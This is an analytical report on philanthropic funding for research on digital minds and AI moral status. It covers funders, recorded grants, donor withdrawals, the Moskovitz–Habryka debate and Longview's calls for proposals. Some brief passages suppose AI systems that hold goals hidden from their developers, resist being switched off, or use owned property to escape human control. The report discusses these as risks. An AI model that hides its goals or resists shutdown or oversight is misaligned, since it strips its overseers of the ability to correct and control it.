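The move probably changed less than it might seem, because the money still comes from McCaleb and some of the same people oversee it. Seemay Chou, whom Astera Institute lists as its co-founder and president, also chairs The Navigation Fund. Astera may have different priorities, though, since its own large programme is in neuroscience.

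The fund's annual giving is unclear. An early version of the EA Forum page *The Navigation Fund* listed a target of $20 million a year across several causes, but the title of a 2023 post in its reference list gave $20 million a year for AI safety alone. Editors later removed the target from the page. Neither version included a figure for digital minds.

According to Granted, Astera had $2.62 billion in assets and gave away $83.3 million in 2024, but $81.7 million of this went into donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity from which the donor can recommend grants later. The money counts as given when it enters the account, even if no researcher receives any of it for years. Astera's direct grants to other organisations in 2024, for all purposes, therefore came to at most $1.6 million.

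### Longview's donors

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018. It advises multiple donors, who decide whether to follow its recommendations. Longview does not publish which of them pay for work on digital minds.

The FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's main vehicle for giving to causes linked to effective altruism, gave Longview $15 million, Fortune (2022) reported. Longview's website listed the fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, and one of the fund's advisers, the philosopher William MacAskill, among Longview's own advisers. The money came about three years before Longview's first call on digital sentience, so it should not be counted as funding for the field.

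A client's money can reach a researcher in two main ways. Longview may recommend a particular grant, which the client then makes. Or the client may pay into one of Longview's own funds, such as its fund for digital minds, and leave the choice of projects to Longview's staff. Donors kept some discretion even in the 2025 joint call, since Longview told fellowship applicants that donors would decide on requests for additional resources.

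Fellowship money may go to a university, which pays the fellow a salary, or directly to the fellow as a stipend. A university provides benefits and some oversight, while direct payment lets Longview support people without an academic post.

Longview directed more than $60 million to AI work in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. Longview has not disclosed the share for digital minds, although it offers to tell interested donors about its grantees on request. Some of the vetted projects still had no funder after the 2025 call, which suggests that even a few million dollars was hard to find at that point. In its 2026 call, Longview said it expected typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million. The top of that range is more than four times what the Montreal project received.

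### Jaan Tallinn's fund and EA Funds

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is one of the largest individual funders of work on AI risk. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which calls itself a "virtual fund" because it mainly organises applications and evaluations for donors, who then decide where to give.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it began in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had received the money from Jaan Tallinn. The same $2 million could therefore be counted three times, as Tallinn's donation, the Initiative's grant and the new fund's budget, giving a false total of $6 million.

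The fund distributed about $35 million in 89 grants in 2025 and expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026. Most of its grants aim to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Tallinn's priorities include liability laws, limits on the speed of AI development, and hardware that would let people control AI systems, but not machine sentience. There is no record of the fund making a grant for research on that subject. Tallinn is important to the history of AI safety but, on the available evidence, he does not appear to be a major funder of machine sentience research.

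EA Funds usually makes smaller grants. Its Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. In 2026 EA Funds announced that it was closing this fund and starting the Transformative AI Fund, with a full-time team under Lowe Lundin, who previously led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation.

The new fund will consider grants for digital sentience but expects them to be part of "a small minority of grants". It started with about $1 million and hopes to raise much more. If a tenth of the first million went to digital sentience, the field would receive $100,000, less than the $150,000 that EA Funds states as the usual upper limit for one grant.

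Small grants can matter in a field with few organisations. EA Funds thinks a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and many larger funders do not make grants of that size. The Transformative AI Fund accepts applications from anyone at any time, so researchers do not have to wait for a call for proposals or know someone on Coefficient's staff. It also plans to publish quarterly reports that break down its spending by cause and include private grants in the totals. If it does, it could be the first of these funders to report regularly how much it spends on digital sentience.

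### The grants on record

The table below lists the publicly recorded grants to the field. The dates for the 2021 grants come from the grant pages, and the date for New York University is the date of the announcement.

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | Rethink Priorities | $315,500 | Moral patienthood and moral weight, mainly of animals | No |
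| September 2021 | Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | Université de Montréal | $210,552 | AI consciousness and moral patienthood | Yes |
| November 2021 | Good Ventures, through Open Philanthropy | Mila | $237,931 | The same project | Yes |
| May 2024 | Probably Polaris Ventures, perhaps with others | New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program | $6,000,000 | Endowment | Yes |
| 2025 | Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund | Fellows and projects from the joint call | Undisclosed | Research, applied work and career changes | Amount unknown |
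| 2026 | Longview | Applicants to its second call | Undisclosed | Research, applied work and career changes | Amount unknown |

The evidence that Polaris contributed to the endowment is indirect. The university's programme is among the foundation's past grants, and the announcement appears on the foundation's EA Forum page.

The three counted grants add up to $6,448,483, so the defensible total is about $6.4 million. Including the Rethink Priorities grants would raise it to about $6.8 million.

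Researchers on machine sentience have been able to spend well under $6.4 million from these three grants. The $6 million endowment makes up 93% of that total, and the university's programme studies animals as well as AI systems. The recipient of an endowment usually invests the money and spends only part of the return. If the university spends 4% a year, a common rate, the endowment would provide $240,000 a year.

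On the other hand, the count leaves out everything funded through the 2025 call. The terms of that call set direct funding for fellows at $80,000 to $125,000 a year for one or two years. Supporting a hypothetical 20 such fellows for two years each would cost $3.2 million to $5 million, before any grants to organisations. The true total is almost certainly higher than $6.4 million and could easily be twice as high.

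Some larger sums look relevant but belong elsewhere:

- The $2.5 million of projects left over from the 2025 call had no funder, so it measures demand for money and not spending.
- Open Philanthropy's $3.3 million for Longview's running costs helped pay for advice on every subject Longview covers.
- The foundation now called Macroscopic committed $18 million to research on cooperation between AI systems, which is a different field.
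- Astera's plan to spend more than $600 million is for neuroscience.

Adding the first three and the Rethink Priorities grants to the $6.4 million would bring the total to about $31 million, and including Astera's plan would bring it to more than $630 million. Estimates of the field's funding can differ by a factor of 100 depending on what people include, even when they agree about every grant.

Joint programmes make double counting easy. If Macroscopic paid for a fellowship through the 2025 call, the payment could appear in Macroscopic's total, Longview's and the call's. A count should record it once, under the original donor, and treat Longview as an intermediary. The same rule applies to the Long-Term Future Fund, which passed on money from Open Philanthropy.

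### Compared with AI safety

AI safety receives far more money from the same group of funders. The figures below are for 2025.

| Funder | Amount given or directed | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | Public grants from its AI fund and its fund for global catastrophic risks |
| Longview | more than $60 million | AI work |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $35 million | Mostly AI risk |
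| Macroscopic | about $30 million | All its causes, including animal welfare |

These figures are less reliable than audited accounts. Coefficient's is the sum of the grants in its public database, so it leaves out any private ones. Macroscopic's comes from a page that EA Forum members can edit, and it is too high for AI safety alone because it includes the foundation's other causes. The rows may also overlap where one funder gives through another, so adding them together could count some money twice.

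The difference in funding between the fields is too large for these problems to matter much. The grants on record for machine sentience total $6.4 million over more than five years. Spread over the five years from 2021 to 2025, they average $1.3 million a year, or 0.3% of what Coefficient spent on AI safety in 2025. If the true amount were ten times larger, it would still be only about 3%.

The comparison is strongest for Coefficient, whose recorded spending on machine sentience is tiny beside its spending on AI safety. It is much weaker for Macroscopic, which names AI welfare as one of its main priorities and could be spending a substantial part of its budget on it. If a quarter of Macroscopic's 2025 grants went to AI welfare, those grants alone would exceed the total recorded since 2021.

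## What happened when large donors withdrew

When most of a field's money comes from one donor, researchers can lose their funding for reasons unrelated to their work, such as the donor going bankrupt or losing interest. Research on digital minds has been exposed to both risks. FTX collapsed in November 2022, with little documented damage to the field. In 2024, Good Ventures decided not to fund the subject, which closed off for more than a year what was probably the field's largest potential source of money.

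### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million that year. A reader commenting on the launch announcement asked why it left out non-human sentience. The fund replied that it counted non-human sentient beings as moral patients, but wrote mostly about humanity because it thought humanity's path was the main thing it could influence to benefit both humans and non-humans.

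That principle would cover a sentient machine, but it is unclear whether the fund ever paid for research on one. By mid-June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, according to its update (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It sorted them into 11 areas, none of which was digital minds, and the first examples it highlighted covered subjects such as AI safety, biosecurity and forecasting.

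A small grant for work on digital minds could still be part of the $20 million the fund reported for AI or the $3 million it reported for "values and reflective processes". The fund also gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, budgets for recommending grants. Of their 168 grants, 110 were for less than $50,000, so a grant to pay one philosopher for a few months would be easy to miss. The fund described its grant to Longview as support for grantmaking on global priorities research, nuclear weapons policy and other long-term issues, and did not mention digital minds.

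The FTX Future Fund's staff resigned less than nine months after the fund opened. They said it would probably be unable to honour many grants it had committed to, Reynolds (2022) reported in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (2023), some university researchers never received money the fund had promised them, and others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to. None of the known cases involved research on digital minds.

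The field may have suffered indirectly, because FTX had been one of the two largest sources of effective altruist money and many projects now needed other donors. The Sentience Institute (2022), a think tank whose main focus that year was digital minds, wrote in its end-of-year summary that it had substantial room for more funding. But an economic downturn preceded FTX's failure, and there is no evidence that the institute had been relying on the Future Fund.

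Dustin Moskovitz, the other large donor, later wrote that when FTX appeared, "it felt like plurality was happening", and that after its collapse he became fixated on the shortage of other funders. He had not thought two large donors were enough, but he had expected more to follow.

### Good Ventures stops expanding

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of sub-causes and, by default, enter no new causes in the near term. The sub-causes made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and it still expected its total giving to grow. It had added many new areas over the previous couple of years, each of which took up its leaders' time, and it now wanted to focus on fewer areas that its leaders felt "more bought in" to. It told the grantees losing funding that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

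Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, shared the announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum in *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He gave research on the potential moral patienthood of digital minds as an example of an area his staff had been interested in exploring but Good Ventures did not plan to fund. He asked anyone else who might fund such work to get in touch.

Good Ventures had paid for the Montreal project in 2021 but had never made digital minds a focus area, so the subject came under the rule against new causes. Forum readers nevertheless listed it alongside areas that Good Ventures was leaving, such as wild animal welfare and the welfare of farmed shrimp. The field mainly lost grants that Open Philanthropy's staff might have recommended later, and nobody has published an estimate of their total value.

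The 5% figure shows how small the field was compared with the donor, though it doesn't measure that loss. If Good Ventures gave away $1 billion a year, for example, 5% would be $50 million, nearly eight times the $6.4 million in recorded grants for machine sentience.

### The risk of relying on one funder

Berger warned that such heavy reliance on one funder was a "structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks. He wanted more donors because a field with several donors depends less on any one of them, and because Good Ventures would spend less time and energy on a field if it were not by far the largest funder there.

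As a hypothetical example of what having more donors can and cannot do, suppose that any donor has a 20% chance of leaving a field in a given year.

| | One donor | Three equal donors who decide independently |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing all funding | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% |
| Chance of losing some funding | 20% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) = about 49% |
| Average share of funding lost | 20% | 20% |

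With three donors, the field loses money more often but almost never loses all of it at once. An organisation can usually keep going after losing a third of its budget, but if it loses everything it has to dismiss its staff, who may not come back. Having several donors helps less if they don't act independently. A crash in technology shares or a scandal in effective altruism could drive several away together. Donors can also share a financial risk without working together. Macroscopic's fortune, for example, came partly from FTX tokens.

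Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that Open Philanthropy had helped create the problem. He had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightspeed Grants, a programme meant to help donors besides Jaan Tallinn give money away. By his account, Open Philanthropy declined to fund Lightspeed's development and its staff discouraged him from working on either project. Another reader objected that Tallinn was the natural person to pay for them. Habryka conceded that declining to provide funding was not a crazy decision, but thought the discouragement had done more harm. Moskovitz said he was sorry to hear this and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the time people had lost.

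In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025), Open Philanthropy described its new work with other funders as a major change in direction and reported a surprising degree of early success.

### Moskovitz and Habryka on digital minds

Much of the public evidence about Good Ventures' reasons comes from the discussion under *An update from Good Ventures*. One reader asked why digital minds would take up so much more of the donors' attention than technical work on AI safety. Habryka guessed that "limited capacity" was a euphemism, that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna probably didn't think the areas were valuable, and that Open Philanthropy had no time to persuade them. He also guessed that the couple wanted to avoid subjects that seemed "weird" or could damage their public reputation.

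Moskovitz denied the first guess, saying he believed all of the areas were valuable, at least in expectation. He called the second guess basically right, but said the burden fell on the effective altruism movement as well as on him and Tuna. For example, he worried that research on digital minds would encourage people to think that AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humans, which he called "Terminator scenarios". AI can cause a catastrophe in many other ways, and it doesn't need to feel anything to be dangerous.

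He later took this back and added a note that readers had universally misunderstood what he thought he was affirming. In another comment, he wrote that he had not meant to argue against work on digital minds and that he saw them "as within the circle of moral concern". He hoped another funder would pay for the work and help explain and defend it. As he understood it, the field did not need much money at that stage, but he felt fully occupied with AI safety.

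Quoting the "Terminator" remark as his settled view would therefore be unfair. He still believed, however, that the work placed a burden on its funders, and that the burden would be lighter if more donors shared it.

Habryka said he would be very surprised if work on digital minds hurt the movement's reputation, and he thought intelligent people would see why someone might study the question. He also objected on moral grounds. People who work on AI safety want to control AI systems, and he wrote that a movement that does so without asking whether those systems matter morally has "pretty seriously lost its path".

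Habryka argued more broadly that to make progress on difficult problems, researchers have to be free to follow an argument to its conclusion, even when other people find the conclusion strange or taboo. He wanted funders to judge researchers by standards such as intellectual consistency and accurate predictions, not by possible effects on one donor's reputation. He thought Good Ventures was closer to blacklisting certain methods, associations and conclusions than to reducing its number of priorities. Moskovitz answered that he was trying to pick fewer battles, and that he had cut areas where he had little conviction and expected the most pain.

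Habryka had a personal stake in the new policy because he understood it to rule out Open Philanthropy grants to Lightcone, even though Lightcone works on AI safety. That is a reason for caution about his description of the policy as a whole, but it does not make his argument about digital minds wrong.

### The evidence about reputation

Neither man had much evidence about how the public would react. One reader pointed out that most of the past year's bad press about effective altruism had concerned FTX and AI risk, and that Good Ventures would keep funding work on AI risk. Moskovitz agreed that criticism would continue, but said he came from the "less is less" school of public relations. Another reader said that even his highly educated friends found it strange to spend money on the welfare of future AI systems. He could easily imagine a hostile article about millions of dollars spent on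 robot minds that do not exist while real people and animals suffer.

The press coverage is better evidence than a few conversations, but hardly anyone had spent money on digital minds by 2024, so journalists had little to attack. A quiet year when the field had a few small grants doesn't show how journalists would treat it if it received $50 million.

Habryka also thought that avoiding strange subjects would cost the movement money. He believed that work on questions such as insect suffering and uploaded minds had helped attract Tallinn, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Moskovitz doubted that these donors would have stayed away without Open Philanthropy's support for such work. McCaleb's foundation later helped pay for the 2025 call on digital sentience. This fits Habryka's view that unusual subjects appeal to some donors, but it doesn't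 show that Open Philanthropy's earlier grants drew McCaleb in.

Readers also disagreed about whether digital minds could be separated from AI safety at all. One reader suggested paying AI systems to reveal that their goals differ from those of their developers. To make such an offer, people would need to know whether the system has preferences and what it would accept. Another reader was sceptical, because the system would have good reason to suspect a trick. If the first reader is right, some research on digital minds is also safety research, and a donor focused on AI safety has a reason to fund it.

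### Attention and expected value

Moskovitz objected when people reduced his concerns to public relations. He listed energy, attention, stress and political influence, and said all were more finite than money. This explains how he could think an area valuable and still not fund it. The equation effective altruists use to compare causes measures the good done per extra dollar, but a donor short of time has to consider the good done per hour of attention.

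Suppose two grants, one of them for AI safety, would each take 20 hours of a donor's time. The figures are invented, and one unit is the good that a dollar does in the AI safety grant.

| Grant | Size | Good per dollar | Total good | Good per hour of the donor's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds | $200,000 | 10 units | 2 million units | 100,000 units |
| AI safety | $10 million | 1 unit | 10 million units | 500,000 units |

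The digital minds grant is ten times better per dollar but five times worse per hour of the donor's time. Small new fields often have this problem because they can't absorb large grants, and the donor has to learn about them from the beginning, however neglected they are.

Open Philanthropy's staff existed partly so that Moskovitz and Tuna would not have to study every grant themselves. But Moskovitz wrote that he had disagreed with the results too often to trust people in the community by default, and that he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. He also felt responsible for the grants no matter who chose them.

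Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where many people dislike him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He says he never voted for Boudin. In 2019 he and Tuna funded a group for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. A public statement explaining this did little to change the story.

One reader suggested that Good Ventures could endow an independent grantmaker. Moskovitz had once proposed this, but his team told him that critics would still hold him responsible for its choices. Habryka agreed that they would, but still favoured an endowment because he thought it would make the field's funders more diverse.

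Habryka also thought that Moskovitz overestimated the need to defend each grant. He argued that billionaires spend fortunes on yachts without explaining themselves, and that this rarely affects the rest of what they do. The comparison is not very close, because people don't usually see a yacht as a statement of its owner's political or moral beliefs. Moskovitz still acknowledged the downside of his choice, writing that he preferred to forgo potential value even where funding seemed to have positive expected value.

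Some readers saw a danger in having many donors, because no single donor could stop grants that harm the whole movement, and the new donors might be less careful than Moskovitz. One reader cited how quickly FTX money had gone to projects that looked bad and, in his opinion, were bad. More donors would protect research on digital minds from one person's change of mind, but weak or embarrassing projects would be harder to block.

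### Good Ventures becomes open to the field again

On October 1, 2025, Berger commented on his original post that Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds and AI moral patienthood that Open Philanthropy recommended. His staff had not yet decided where such work would fit or whether to hold a public call for applications. Good Ventures would also consider, case by case, a wider range of grants in a few other areas, including right-of-centre AI policy.

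Berger gave no reason for the change. Public interest in AI consciousness had grown since 2024, and Longview, Macroscopic and The Navigation Fund had announced their joint call on May 28, 2025, according to *Digital sentience funding opportunities* (2025). Moskovitz had asked for other funders, so their arrival may have eased his worry about bearing the costs alone, but this is a guess from the order of events. Berger said the change was not a huge update because Open Philanthropy now worked with more donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects either way.

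In early October 2026, a year after Berger's comment, there was still no public record of a new Good Ventures grant for digital minds. The Digital Minds Newsletter named none in its review of 2025, and the public call of 2026 came from Longview Philanthropy, not from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Good Ventures may have made private grants, or Coefficient may have directed other donors' money to the field, so outsiders can't yet tell how much the change of policy has affected funding.

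### Who had the final say

In 2024, Open Philanthropy's staff wanted to explore digital minds but could not use Good Ventures' money to do so. Good Ventures said the decision was its own. The involvement of its donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, had varied over the years. Berger wrote that they had become more engaged, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input.

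Staff still have considerable influence over what reaches the donors. When Good Ventures reopened the field to funding, it did so only for work that Open Philanthropy recommended. Staff could also take a rejected idea to someone else, as Berger did when he asked other donors to come forward. An adviser with many clients can therefore cope with one client's refusal much better than an adviser with only one.

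Good Ventures' withdrawal didn't stop other donors from funding the field. New York University announced its $6 million endowment in May 2024, and the joint call opened a year later, when Good Ventures was still not funding this research. Researchers seeking support in that period had to turn to a handful of other funders, most of whom were new to the subject and had far less to give.

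## How calls for proposals choose people and questions

Since 2025, the main way to get funding for research on digital minds through an open application has been two public calls for proposals from Longview Philanthropy. Longview ran the first, the Digital Sentience Consortium, with Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund, and ran the second alone in 2026. Each call set out who could apply, which questions interested the funders and how they would compare applicants. The field has so few funders, and researchers plan their work partly around what might be funded, so these terms can influence even people who never receive a grant.

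### The terms of the two calls

Both calls had three tracks. Project grants pay for new organisations, new programmes at existing ones, and applied academic work. Research fellowships support scholars for one or two years. The third track supports students and professionals who want to move into the field. Longview Philanthropy called these awards "career transition fellowships" in 2025 (*Career Transition Fellowships on Digital Sentience*) and "career development fellowships" in 2026.

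| | 2025 call | 2026 call |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | July 9, 2025 | July 24, 2026 |
| Project grants | No stated size | Typically $50,000 to $2 million |
| Research fellowship through a university | $55,000 to $100,000 a year | $55,000 to $120,000 a year |
| Research fellowship paid directly | $80,000 to $125,000 a year | $80,000 to $150,000 a year |
| Fields for research fellowships | Computer science, neuroscience and other technical subjects, plus exceptional legal scholars and applied social scientists | Computer science, neuroscience, related technical subjects, law, medicine and applied social science |
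| Career fellowships | Stipend depends on the person and place | Stipend depends on the person and place |
| Outside reviewers named | None | Future Impact Group, for career fellowships |

The highest research salaries rose by 20% between Longview Philanthropy's 2025 fellowship terms and its 2026 call, while the lowest stayed the same. A fellow who receives $150,000 directly may not be much better off than one who earns $120,000 at a university. The university fellow also gets benefits and a research budget worth 10% of salary, while the directly funded fellow has to pay for health insurance and conference travel out of the stipend.

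Applicants had six weeks to respond to the first call. The June 2026 issue of The Digital Minds Newsletter, *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, included the second call, but Longview Philanthropy did not announce it on the Effective Altruism Forum until July 6, four days before the original deadline. Longview then extended the deadline by two weeks for all applicants.

Longview Philanthropy asked for two to five paragraphs about a project in 2025, and for 200 to 1,500 words in 2026. Short forms let newcomers apply with little effort, but they also leave reviewers with little to read about the work itself, so reviewers probably have to rely more on an applicant's record and references.

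Longview judges project grants mainly on their potential impact, the applicants' track record and interest in the subject, and the cost. For research fellowships, it looks for interest and evidence of research promise, such as publications. Career fellows need interest, signs that they could have an impact, and a good plan. Longview added in both years, for every track, that ideal applicants would understand how the subject interacts with catastrophic or existential risk from AI. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

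Longview also asked applicants what they would do without the money. In 2025 it asked fellowship applicants to name their most likely alternative funder and estimate their chances of getting that funding. Effective altruists often ask this question because they measure a grant by the difference it makes. If a researcher has a 70% chance of getting the same money elsewhere, the grant adds on average only 30% of the value of the work. The answer is a formal criterion only for the 2026 career fellowships, where Longview gives priority to people who could not easily do the work otherwise or whose existing funding restricts them.

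### What changed in 2026

Zach Freitas-Groff, the Longview Philanthropy programme officer responsible for the area, acknowledged in Longview's announcement that much of the second call repeats the first. The 2025 call for applied work had already described research on valence as urgent and asked for studies of introspection, self-reports and governance. The second call differs mostly in how much space and detail it gives these subjects.

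Freitas-Groff thinks researchers have neglected valence, the experience of something as good or bad, compared with the question of whether AI systems are conscious. He writes that even philosophers have said far less about what valence is, and even less about what it could mean for an AI model. Anyone who wants to improve a model's welfare needs to understand this. For example, letting a model end unpleasant conversations helps only if some conversations are bad for the model and researchers can tell which.

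He wants more work on self-reports for a different reason. He says there was a lot of progress in the year before the second call, and he would like researchers to argue about what the results mean and find out when and why language models describe themselves accurately.

AI agents also got their own heading in 2026. In 2025, trade between humans and AI systems was one idea in a list about governance. By 2026 agents were acting more independently, and Freitas-Groff noted that people had discussed interactions between agents as a safety problem but had said less about how these affect the agents' own interests, if they have any. Longview is now willing to fund trials of arrangements that would let agents interact beneficially, as well as research.

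The 2026 examples of governance work put less emphasis than the 2025 examples on what people might owe AI systems, and more on what AI systems might owe people. The 2025 list included "economic or political rights" for AI systems. The 2026 list omits these and adds duties to uphold the law, outside auditors, new corporate structures and the risk of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose control of their society to AI. Both lists are only illustrations, so a lawyer could still propose a study of AI rights.

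The clearest new restriction, found only in the 2026 call, is Longview's reluctance to fund pure theory of mind. Freitas-Groff (zdgroff on the Forum) had expressed a similar doubt a year earlier, writing that he used to think there was little to do on AI sentience besides philosophy of mind and perhaps some ethics, and that he had not been sure either would make much progress.

A reasonable argument for this restriction is that universities already employ many philosophers to think about consciousness, so a grant for one more theory would add little to a large literature, while hardly anyone is paid to study valence in language models. It is also reasonable to object that a researcher who checks an AI system against a theory of consciousness learns something about the system only if the theory is roughly right. A funder that pays only for the checking relies on philosophy departments to do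 the harder part. That seems acceptable as long as those departments exist and Longview's budget is small.

### Three invented applicants

Three imaginary people show how the terms might work in practice. Longview has not published its decisions on individual applications, so these examples are an interpretation of the two texts.

The first applicant is a philosopher of mind who has published two papers arguing that only living things can be conscious. She wants two years to write a book defending this view. Her first problem is her subject rather than her scepticism, since philosophy does not qualify for a research fellowship in either year. Longview makes exceptions for people without a doctorate but mentions none for people whose doctorate is in another subject. In 2026 it directed people from other backgrounds to its project grants and career fellowships, which can pay for postdoctoral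 research or free an academic from teaching.

Her book would also be at a disadvantage in 2026 because it would count as pure theory. She could improve her chances by connecting it to governance and asking how companies and courts should act when experts disagree about whether consciousness requires life. If it does, a brain simulation on a chip would feel nothing, however closely it copied a person, and a company could ignore its apparent distress. The new book would use the same philosophy, but she would spend much of her time on a subject she had not planned to study.

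Her scepticism might help her application. Longview added a warning to the 2026 call that people could suffer economic and psychological harm by wrongly attributing moral status to AI systems, and a sceptic is well placed to study that risk. She would do worse if reviewers thought she was certain of her conclusion, since Longview prefers open-minded work to advocacy.

The machine learning researcher has a new doctorate in computer science. He plants a concept in a language model's internal states and tests whether the model can report it. He qualifies for a research fellowship in both years, and Longview's list of example topics for 2025 includes reliable introspection. He can also request computing resources, which the philosopher has little use for. If he trained in an AI safety programme, he can probably explain that his work bears on catastrophic risk because a model that reports its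 internal states accurately would be easier to supervise.

His application is weaker because many other people now work on introspection, so a reviewer who shares Freitas-Groff's view of what is neglected might prefer someone who studies valence. It is also weaker if he admits that an AI company would hire him to do the same experiments, because that means a fellowship would make less difference.

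The lawyer, who has an American law degree, wants to study whether an AI agent could own property or be sued. She benefits most from the changes between the two calls. In 2025 Longview would consider only "exceptional" legal scholars for its research fellowships, although its example topics included legal standards for recognising digital minds. In 2026 it listed law alongside computer science and neuroscience, and added the "legal position" of AI systems to the call's subjects. Freitas-Groff also wrote that he had become relatively more interested in how society should respond to AI systems that have moral status or seem to.

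She would struggle with the clause about existential risk, because an ordinary legal career would not have taught her about it. She could address it by asking, for instance, whether an AI system that owns property could use that property to avoid human control. Many British solicitors have neither a doctorate nor the American degree that Longview accepts in its place, so a solicitor with the same plan would also have to persuade the reviewers that his experience was equivalent.

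### Knowledge of AI risk as a filter

Longview has a good reason for preferring applicants who understand AI risk. Concern for AI systems can conflict with controlling them, and a researcher who had never thought about this could design a welfare measure that makes a dangerous system harder to stop. For example, a rule against switching off an AI system without its consent might protect a sentient system, but it would also protect a dangerous one. In its 2026 call, Longview worried about "overzealous sympathy" for AI models that gets in the way of reducing risks.

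The preference also favours people from particular circles. Effective altruists and AI safety researchers have discussed existential risk for years, while a good neuroscientist may never have had a reason to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of applicants from these circles can discuss AI risk well, and that 20% of equally able applicants from elsewhere can. An applicant from these circles would then be four times as likely to meet the preference.

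| | All applicants | Can discuss AI risk well |
|---|---|---|
| From effective altruist or AI safety circles | 30 | 24 |
| From elsewhere | 70 | 14 |
| Share from these circles | 30% | 63% |

If Longview chose at random among the 38 who can discuss AI risk well, people from these circles would receive 63% of the awards despite making up 30% of the applicants, even if nobody deliberately favoured them. The real effect is probably smaller, because Longview describes the ability to discuss AI risk well as ideal but does not require it, and because a capable outsider could learn the basic arguments in a few weeks.

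Who applies also depends on who hears about the call. Freitas-Groff announced both rounds on the Effective Altruism Forum, and in 2025 the movement's opportunities board listed *Request for Proposals, Applied Work on Potential Digital Sentience and Society* under AI safety and policy. A law professor who followed neither site would have needed to hear about it from someone else. The 2026 call reached a wider audience when Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom organisation, shared it with its readers in *Longview Philanthropy Opens Applications for Digital Minds Research, AI Ethics Grants*.

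The career fellowships depend even more on existing connections. In 2026 Longview said successful applicants would typically be degree students or people who already had a mentor. Freitas-Groff had estimated a year earlier that only a few dozen people worked full-time on these questions, so there are few mentors to choose from. A newcomer usually starts on a question that interests the mentor, and the mentor's references help with the next application. Most academic fields train people this way, and it would be hard to train anyone otherwise, but in a field this small each mentor has a lot of influence.

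Longview can also influence fellows after it selects them. It may refer a fellow to a university or other host and make the award conditional on accepting a place there. Fellows in both rounds receive an invitation to the annual summit of New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which had around 80 participants in April 2026. The summit is valuable for newcomers, who can meet much of the profession in two days, but it also means that they hear many of the same arguments from the same people.

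### Room for disagreement

The terms leave fellows considerable freedom over what they study. Longview asks for research plans only to judge the applicant, and in 2025 it told applicants it was not interested in funding specific proposals. The machine learning researcher could win a fellowship with his plan to test self-reports, decide after six months that self-reports are worthless as evidence, and spend the rest of the year explaining why. Funding for a second year depends on meeting the programme's requirements, and Longview's published terms set no requirement about what a fellow concludes.

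This is good evidence that Longview does not use fellowships to order particular results, but weaker evidence that it does not steer research at all, because a funder can also influence a field by choosing people. Someone who convinced reviewers of a commitment to "high-impact work of plausible practical relevance" will probably not use the fellowship to study a topic with little practical relevance, such as the metaphysics of colour. Project grants leave less freedom, since applicants have to submit a proposal and a budget and defend the project's likely effects.

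Longview stated a preference for open-minded work over advocacy in both years, in slightly different words. In 2026 it also said that public discussion could go wrong through excessive sympathy for AI models or through refusal to accept future evidence about their internal states. Applicants who wanted to campaign for or against AI rights would fit this poorly. However, a reviewer who finds AI sentience plausible may be quicker to see closed-mindedness in a confident sceptic than in a confident believer.

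Longview's 2026 call also invited work by religious scholars and by researchers outside the few countries where the field is concentrated. Some religious contributors would disagree sharply with the field's usual assumptions. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported in June 2026 that Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas*, denies that AI systems have experiences. That month, the New York University center and Eleos AI hosted a discussion of the encyclical with two Catholic philosophers, one of whom has argued that God could give a soul to a sufficiently human-like machine. Longview's invitation would cover Catholic scholars who agree with the Pope and those who don't, but there is no public record yet of whether it has funded either.

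Freitas-Groff described his method in 2025 as "hits-based", which means trying a range of approaches and expecting a few successes to make up for the failures. He added that he was most excited about work that looks good under several worldviews. This method gives a funder a reason to support people who disagree with one another, because the funder doesn't know in advance who is right.

### Who judges the applications

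When he announced the first call, Freitas-Groff wrote that nothing in particular qualified him to be one of the field's few grantmakers, since he was an economist by training and had never studied philosophy or computer science. He had taken up the work because he thought it was important and badly neglected.

He deserves credit for saying so, and as an economist he may be less attached than a philosopher to any one theory of consciousness. His training could still affect which applications succeed. A grantmaker who cannot check the mathematics in a proposal has to ask someone who can, or rely on publications and references. Both are reasonable, but they favour applicants whom established researchers already know.

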